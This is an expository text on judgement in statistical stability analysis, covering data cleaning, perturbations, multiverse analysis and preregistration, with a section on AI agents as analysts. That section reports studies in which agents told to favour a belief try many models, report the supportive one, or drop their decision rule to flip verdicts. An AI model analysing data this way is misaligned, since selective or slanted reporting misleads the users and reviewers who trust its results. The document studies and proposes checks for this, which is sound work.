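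## Where human judgement enters, and how to check it

The one-page report on the gene study depends on many choices that people had to make without a formula, such as holding out 60 patients, normalizing the measurements in two ways and setting the pass mark at 80%. An analyst can compute a stability measure $s(T; \mathbf{D}, \Lambda)$ for any target and any perturbations, sensible or not. Shuffling the labels can show how much stability would arise from noise alone, but it can't measure the consequences of pursuing the wrong gene.

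Data can narrow some of the choices. Repeated measurements show how large the measurement error is, and testing on held-out patients shows which models predict badly, but someone still has to decide how much prediction error is acceptable.

### Who has the knowledge for each decision

The analyst usually makes all the decisions, although other people often know more about them.

| Decision | Who knows most | What the gene group could ask them |
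|---|---|---|
| What has to stay stable | The user of the result | Will you act on a single gene, a group of genes or a predicted risk? |
| Which other data could have arisen | The people who collected the data | Why are some entries blank, and how much do two measurements of one sample differ? |
| Which definitions are interchangeable | The domain expert | Do these two tests diagnose the same disease? |
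| Which methods could find the effect | The analyst | Could this model represent a U-shaped relationship? |
| How much change is acceptable | The user, and anyone a mistake would harm | What happens if gene A turns out to be irrelevant? |

### Nineteen cleaned versions of the same data

Rewolinski and Yu measured how much data-cleaning decisions can matter. The students who cleaned the head-injury data were taking a graduate statistics course at Berkeley in 2025. The raw table had 125 columns and many contradictions. For example, the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates consciousness, is the sum of three subscores, but some children's recorded totals didn't match their subscores. A student could drop that child's record or correct the entry in one of several ways. Some students kept fewer than a fifth of the columns, and others dropped nearly a third of the children's records.

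To isolate the effect of data cleaning, Rewolinski and Yu applied a published rule that needs no fitting. It recommends a CT scan for any child with signs of altered mental state or of a skull fracture, with the type of fracture depending on the child's age. The rule's false-negative rate ranged from 0.05% to 0.38% across the 19 students' versions of the data. All the students had kept the columns the rule uses, so this spread came from how they dropped or filled in entries. Rewolinski and Yu then applied the rule to 100 bootstrap samples of each version. The rate varied more between students than across the bootstrap samples of any one version, partly because of some large outliers.

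In a follow-up, they fitted a logistic regression to 70% of each version and tested it on the other 30%, so that the students' choice of columns could matter too. This time they compared interquartile ranges (the width of the middle half of the results), which a few outliers hardly affect. This range was wider across students than across bootstrap samples for 14 of the 19 versions.

The follow-up also contains a value judgement that looks like a technical setting. The model recommended a scan whenever the predicted risk of a serious brain injury exceeded 1 in 313, because an estimated one in 313 head scans given to children leads to a cancer. This threshold treats a missed brain injury and a later cancer as equally bad. Someone who considered the missed injury ten times worse would set the threshold at 1 in 3,130, which would mean fewer missed injuries and more scans. Doctors and families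 are better placed to make that comparison than statisticians.

Only 19 of the 57 students in the class gave permission to use their data, and they may not be typical even of that class, let alone of experienced analysts. Some of the spread may also come from mistakes. The comparison with the bootstrap depends on sample size. Sampling error would be about 15 times as large in a study of 200 patients as in one of 43,000, while disagreements over cleaning wouldn't necessarily grow. In the gene group's study, the choice of patients could easily matter more than the cleaning.

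It is unclear what the rates measure. If 0.05% is the share of serious injuries that the rule misses, that is one in 2,000, but the original study of these children, which Kuppermann and colleagues published in 2009, counted only 376 such injuries, so missing a single one would give 0.27%. The figures may be shares of all the children, or proportions with a percent sign added by mistake. The comparison between students and bootstrap samples holds either way, but the rates are too unclear to quote as the rule's real error.

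Cleaning doesn't always matter this much. *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance for children* (Kornblith, Singh and colleagues, 2022) examined rules for deciding which children with blunt torso injuries need an abdominal scan. (Kornblith is the emergency doctor who later advised the students.) The researchers used data on 12,044 children and varied many preprocessing choices, such as whether to treat the coma score as a number or split it at a threshold. They report that these choices had minimal effect, but they put the results in their online code repository instead of the paper, so most readers will have to trust that claim.

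The two studies are compatible. Kornblith and colleagues varied their own choices, while the students worked separately, and one team may never think of an option that seems obvious to someone else. The studies also used different data and targets.

Kornblith and colleagues also show why the user has to judge what is good enough. Three of the seven predictors in the original rule were stable across several kinds of model: signs of injury to the abdominal wall, a coma score below 14 and abdominal tenderness. In a separate set of 2,188 children, those three alone identified 60 of the 62 who needed treatment for an abdominal injury, as many as all seven did. In the original data, however, they identified only 186 of 201, a sensitivity that Kornblith and colleagues call unacceptably low. The four less stable predictors identified 11 more. A researcher looking for the main signs of injury could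 stop at three predictors, but a doctor deciding whether to send a child home has good reason to want all seven.

### Can an analyst rig the check?

An analyst and a critic could both report their calculations honestly and still reach opposite verdicts on whether a result is stable, because they chose different perturbations. An analyst who wants the result to look stable can leave out one patient at a time or change only the random seed. A critic who wants to discredit it can add a cleaned version of the data with made-up injury locations, or a penalty so large that it removes every gene.

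Yu and Kumbier acknowledge that the choice of perturbations is subjective. They argue that choosing a probability model is also a judgement, so traditional error bars deserve only as much trust as the case for the model behind them. They require analysts to justify each perturbation in the publication and in a public notebook. Readers can then dispute the choices, and a field can gradually work out which perturbations suit its data.

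Choosing perturbations is comparable to choosing a probability model, but it is easier to manipulate. Someone who reports a bootstrap interval for an average has few settings to adjust, and reviewers know the usual ones. A set of perturbations involves dozens of settings and has few conventions, so a biased choice is easier to make and harder to notice. In a randomized experiment, the probability model is also justified partly by the random assignment itself.

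Researchers can test whether written justification lets others contest the choices, and recent experiments with AI agents, language models that write and run their own analysis code, come close to doing so. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents the same data and question but opposite beliefs, for example about whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and chose one to report. The agents' conclusions tended to follow their assigned beliefs. Reviewers then received a summary of each reported analysis, about as detailed as a typical publication. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of 160 analyses. Panels of three human experts reviewed a sample of 40, and in 31 of these most of the panel found no major error.

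Those reviewers could judge the analysis they were given, but they couldn't see the 99 models the agent hadn't reported. A written justification has the same gap if it covers only the final choices.

The notebook that Yu and Kumbier ask for is a real improvement because it contains all the code as well as the reasons. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues asked two AI agents to reproduce 72 published coefficients. The agents matched at most about 1% of them exactly when they had only the written methods, but essentially all of them when they had the original code. The published text had left out several choices about the sample, including how to handle a value that meant "no answer" in the income column.

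But an author can still delete failed attempts from a notebook. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), Bertran, Fogliato and Wu had an AI auditor read the full transcript of every analysis, including the intermediate results. The auditor rejected more than half of the analyses by agents told to look for supporting results, and 21% to 23% of the others. The transcripts probably helped the auditor, though these agents also searched more blatantly than those Miao and colleagues studied.

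Standard checklists can miss choices that matter. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), Bertran and colleagues recovered 1,120 choices from their agents' work, and about a third didn't fit the fixed list of categories they had prepared. One of those unlisted choices changed a conclusion.

Yu and Kumbier's reply therefore works well against a bad choice that appears in the record, but it offers little protection when an analyst picks one defensible choice from many and reports only that one. To guard against this, the record needs a dated log of every analysis, including the abandoned ones.

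Another safeguard is to have one person propose the options and another judge them before anyone sees a result. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, did this with AI agents for ten published studies. One agent listed possible choices, and another rated each as valid, questionable or invalid before any agent computed an estimate for the alternatives. Of 1,857 options, it rated 952 valid and 281 invalid, but even with a written rubric it rated the other 624, about a third, questionable. In three of the studies, it rated the original researchers' main choice invalid. Those researchers might disagree, and an AI agent's rating doesn't settle the matter, but the procedure makes it hard to favour an option because of the result it gives.

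### Multiverse analysis

Other researchers have developed their own ways of dealing with analysts' choices, such as multiverse analysis, in which the analyst lists the defensible options at each step, runs every combination and shows all the results. Yu and Kumbier say that the stability principle naturally leads to this kind of analysis. They developed their version independently, and it adds a prediction check and varies the sample.

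The main worry about multiverse analysis is that it mixes good options with bad ones. Suppose an analysis involves five decisions with two options each, and one option is clearly better every time. Only one of the 32 combinations, or 3%, uses the better option throughout. With three options per decision, the share falls to 0.4%. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, warn that an average over all the combinations can then be almost meaningless, even though the large number of combinations makes it look authoritative.

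Del Giudice and Gangestad give the example of a study of teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. The study included a 25-question scale with a reliability of about 0.80, meaning about 80% of the variation in scores is signal. It also included more than 15,000 measures built from single questions or small subsets of questions, and they estimate the reliability of those with one to four questions at only 0.14 to 0.39. Noisy measures tend to make a real association look weaker.

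That study found that any association was small. As Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman describe in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, another team disputed some of the choices, ran its own multiverse on the same data sets, and found a substantial negative association for girls who used social media. The two findings partly answer different questions, since social media use by girls is narrower than technology use by all teenagers. Rohrer and colleagues fear that every researcher may end up with a personal multiverse. They still value the method for criticizing a study and showing what else it could have reported, but they advise against relying on it too heavily to reach an answer.

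Del Giudice and Gangestad suggest sorting the decisions first. If the options are equivalent in principle, the analyst can vary them freely. If one is better, the analyst should use only that one. If nobody knows whether one is better, the analyst can explore the options but should label the results as exploratory. This is good advice for the gene group too, although the sorting again relies on judgement.

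In supervised learning, a prediction check may also rule out the worse of two measurements, because replacing a reliable measurement with a noisy one usually raises the error on held-out patients. The check can't determine which of two definitions of the disease to use, because the one that is easier to predict may be less useful.

### Hacking intervals and preregistration

*A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results* (Coker, Rudin and King, 2018) proposes hacking intervals, which run from the lowest to the highest value an analyst could obtain from a permitted set of choices. If the permitted choices are the Rashomon set for the two nearly identical genes, with a margin of 0.02, the interval for the first gene's weight runs from about 0 to 2. An analyst who wanted to call that gene irrelevant, or twice as important as it appears in the best model,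 could find a permitted model to support the claim.

A perturbation interval usually leaves out the most extreme estimates, so an analyst can narrow it by adding near-copies of analyses that agree. Suppose eight of ten analyses estimate an effect of 2 and the other two estimate 0. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is 0 to 2. If the analyst adds 30 near-copies of the eight, only 5% of the estimates are 0, and the range shrinks to just 2, while the hacking interval stays at 0 to 2. But adding one absurd analysis with an estimate of −5 to the original ten would stretch the hacking interval to −5 and leave the percentile range unchanged. It makes sense to report both intervals and say which analyses produced the extremes.

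Preregistration means publishing the analysis plan before seeing the results. It makes selective reporting easier to detect, but Del Giudice and Gangestad note that a plan made in advance can still be unusual, with a result that wouldn't hold under other reasonable choices. Rewolinski and Yu worry that preregistration can discourage unexpected discoveries, so they prefer open exploration followed by strong evidence, including stability checks.

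The gene group can combine the two by exploring freely on the training patients, then registering the target, the perturbations and the pass mark before using the held-out patients. Reviewers should still compare the plan with the analysis the group ran. In the immigration study that Alizadeh and colleagues used as a benchmark, a sample of 20 human teams ran about 1.8 times as many models as their registered plans implied.

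### Giving many analysts the same data

One way to check an analyst's choices is to have many people make them independently. Bertran and colleagues describe a study in which 29 teams used the same data on football referees to test whether dark-skinned players were more likely to get red cards. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine didn't. In another study, 164 finance teams tested six hypotheses on shared data. Gao and Xiao report that the spread between teams was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single team's analysis, and that the project took the equivalent of 27 years of work.

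Such studies show what different analysts do, without one person choosing the options. Some fields already have similar evidence without running a dedicated study. In a 2020 lecture, Yu used nine climate models as an example of differences between researchers. Their projections for the change in average global temperature by 2090 ranged from 1.5 to 5.5 degrees.

But some of the spread between teams comes from estimating different quantities. Rohrer and colleagues cite a reanalysis of the football study in which the results varied much less once the researchers kept only analyses that plausibly estimated the same quantity. Teams can also agree on a wrong answer, because analysts who learned from the same textbooks may share the same mistakes.

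### When the analyst is an AI system

AI agents make it cheap to repeat an analysis many times. Gao and Xiao ran 150 agents on a finance task for $1,558. Using agents also introduces new choices, such as which model to use and how to word the prompt. Rewolinski and Yu advise analysts to give the same prompt to several AI systems, reword it without changing its meaning, and check the answers against reliable outside sources. They also recommend asking for code in small pieces, reviewing each piece, and leaving the conclusions to people. They expect the details of this advice to become outdated quickly.

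Evidence supports the advice to use several systems. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, the agents studied ten years of trading in one investment fund. All 50 agents that ran on one Claude model chose the same type of measure for market efficiency, while 87% of the 100 that ran on another chose a different type. Someone who reran only one of these models many times would have greatly underestimated the disagreement. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) adds that one run per system isn't enough, because results can differ between runs of the same task.

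Some of the disagreement arose because agents interpreted the question differently. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, and agents that counted shares found a decline of 4.6%. Both can be right if share prices rose. More runs could not settle which measure matters, because that depends on what the user wants to know.

Letting the agents review one another's work hardly changed the spread. When Gao and Xiao showed them the five top-rated reports, the spread narrowed sharply within some groups, but largely because the agents copied the reports. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, and 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. Agreement between agents that have seen each other's answers is therefore weak evidence of stability, and the same is probably true of human analysts.

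Three studies from 2026 disagree about how easily a user can push an AI analyst towards a conclusion.

| Study | Effect of a stated belief | Effect of an instruction to find support |
|---|---|---|
| Bertran and colleagues | Modest | Support for the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher than with a sceptical prompt |
| Miao and colleagues | Conclusions often opposed each other | Not tested |
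| Alizadeh and colleagues | Methods changed, but average estimates and verdicts didn't | One agent's verdicts went from 10% to 90% support, while its estimates hardly changed |

Experimental design may explain part of the difference. Miao and colleagues had each agent try ten batches of ten models and then report one model. The gap between agents with opposite beliefs was close to zero after the first batch, grew with each later batch, and widened again when the agents chose what to report. Specifying in advance which quantity to estimate didn't remove the gap. Alizadeh and colleagues looked at all the estimates from each run, which leaves less room for selection.

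In that study, the agent that changed its verdict did so mostly by leaving out the rule for turning its estimates into a conclusion. A team that checks only whether the estimates are stable would miss this, so the team should fix the rule before the analysis and apply it themselves rather than leave that to the agent.

Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) turned the stability principle into a test for AI analysts in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*. They gave OpenAI's Codex agent 11 data sets, each with a yes-or-no question, and asked for a score from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). They ran it 100 times on each data set with small changes, such as irrelevant extra columns or an opening statement that the answer was surely yes. They ran it another 100 times after shuffling every column, which removes any real relationship between them. A "yes" passed if the average score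 on the unshuffled data was significantly above 50 and the two sets of scores overlapped by less than 20%.

Five of the eleven data sets passed, although every data set had received a "yes" from at least one run. The agent's confidence was little help. A second agent reviewed each analysis and estimated how often a repeat would give a more positive answer. The rank correlation between its estimates and what happened was only 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data.

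This test also depends on judgement. One data set, on student–teacher ratios in schools, failed because its overlap was 28%, but it would have passed with a limit of 30%. When Rewolinski and colleagues required evidence of an effect that explained more than 1% of the variation, two of the five data sets that had passed no longer did. One of their changes also swapped the column names at random but left the descriptions unchanged. They consider this harmless to an experienced analyst, but a critic could fairly call it absurd, since it might fool a careful person too.

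People weren't much more consistent. When three data scientists scored the 29 human reports on the football data, 76% came out as a "yes", compared with 86% of the agent's analyses. The scores for the human reports also varied more.

Miao and colleagues suggest using AI agents to check human work. Their m-value is the probability that a plausible analysis of the same data would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. In the immigration study, 13.5% of the human analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of what the agents produced. The excess could come from selective reporting or from methods that people use and agents don't. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, all 150 agents fitted the same kind of trend line, while 58% of the human teams in the original finance study had used an approach that no agent tried. The wording of the agents' instructions may have contributed to this difference.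 A low m-value is a good reason to ask the authors how they chose their analysis, but it isn't evidence that they did anything wrong.

### Questions for a reviewer

1. What exactly does the paper claim, and did the authors test that or something easier, such as accuracy?
2. Who chose the perturbations? Did anyone who collected the data or knows the subject approve them?
3. Could each perturbed data set really have arisen, and would a competent analyst defend each model?
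4. Which obvious alternative is missing? If the authors changed only the seed or removed one patient at a time, ask for a second learning method and larger changes to the data.
5. When did the authors choose the target, the perturbations and the pass mark, and is there a dated record?
6. How many analyses did they run in total, and what happened to the ones they left out?
7. Do near-copies of one method dominate the summary? Ask for separate results for each family of models, and for the extremes.
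8. If a choice "made little difference", where are the numbers?
9. Who decided how much instability was acceptable, and who would bear the cost of a mistake?
10. If an AI system did the analysis, which models and prompts did the authors use, how many times did they run it, and who turned the results into a conclusion?
11. Can someone outside the team rerun the code with one choice changed? If so, change the one that looks most convenient for the authors.
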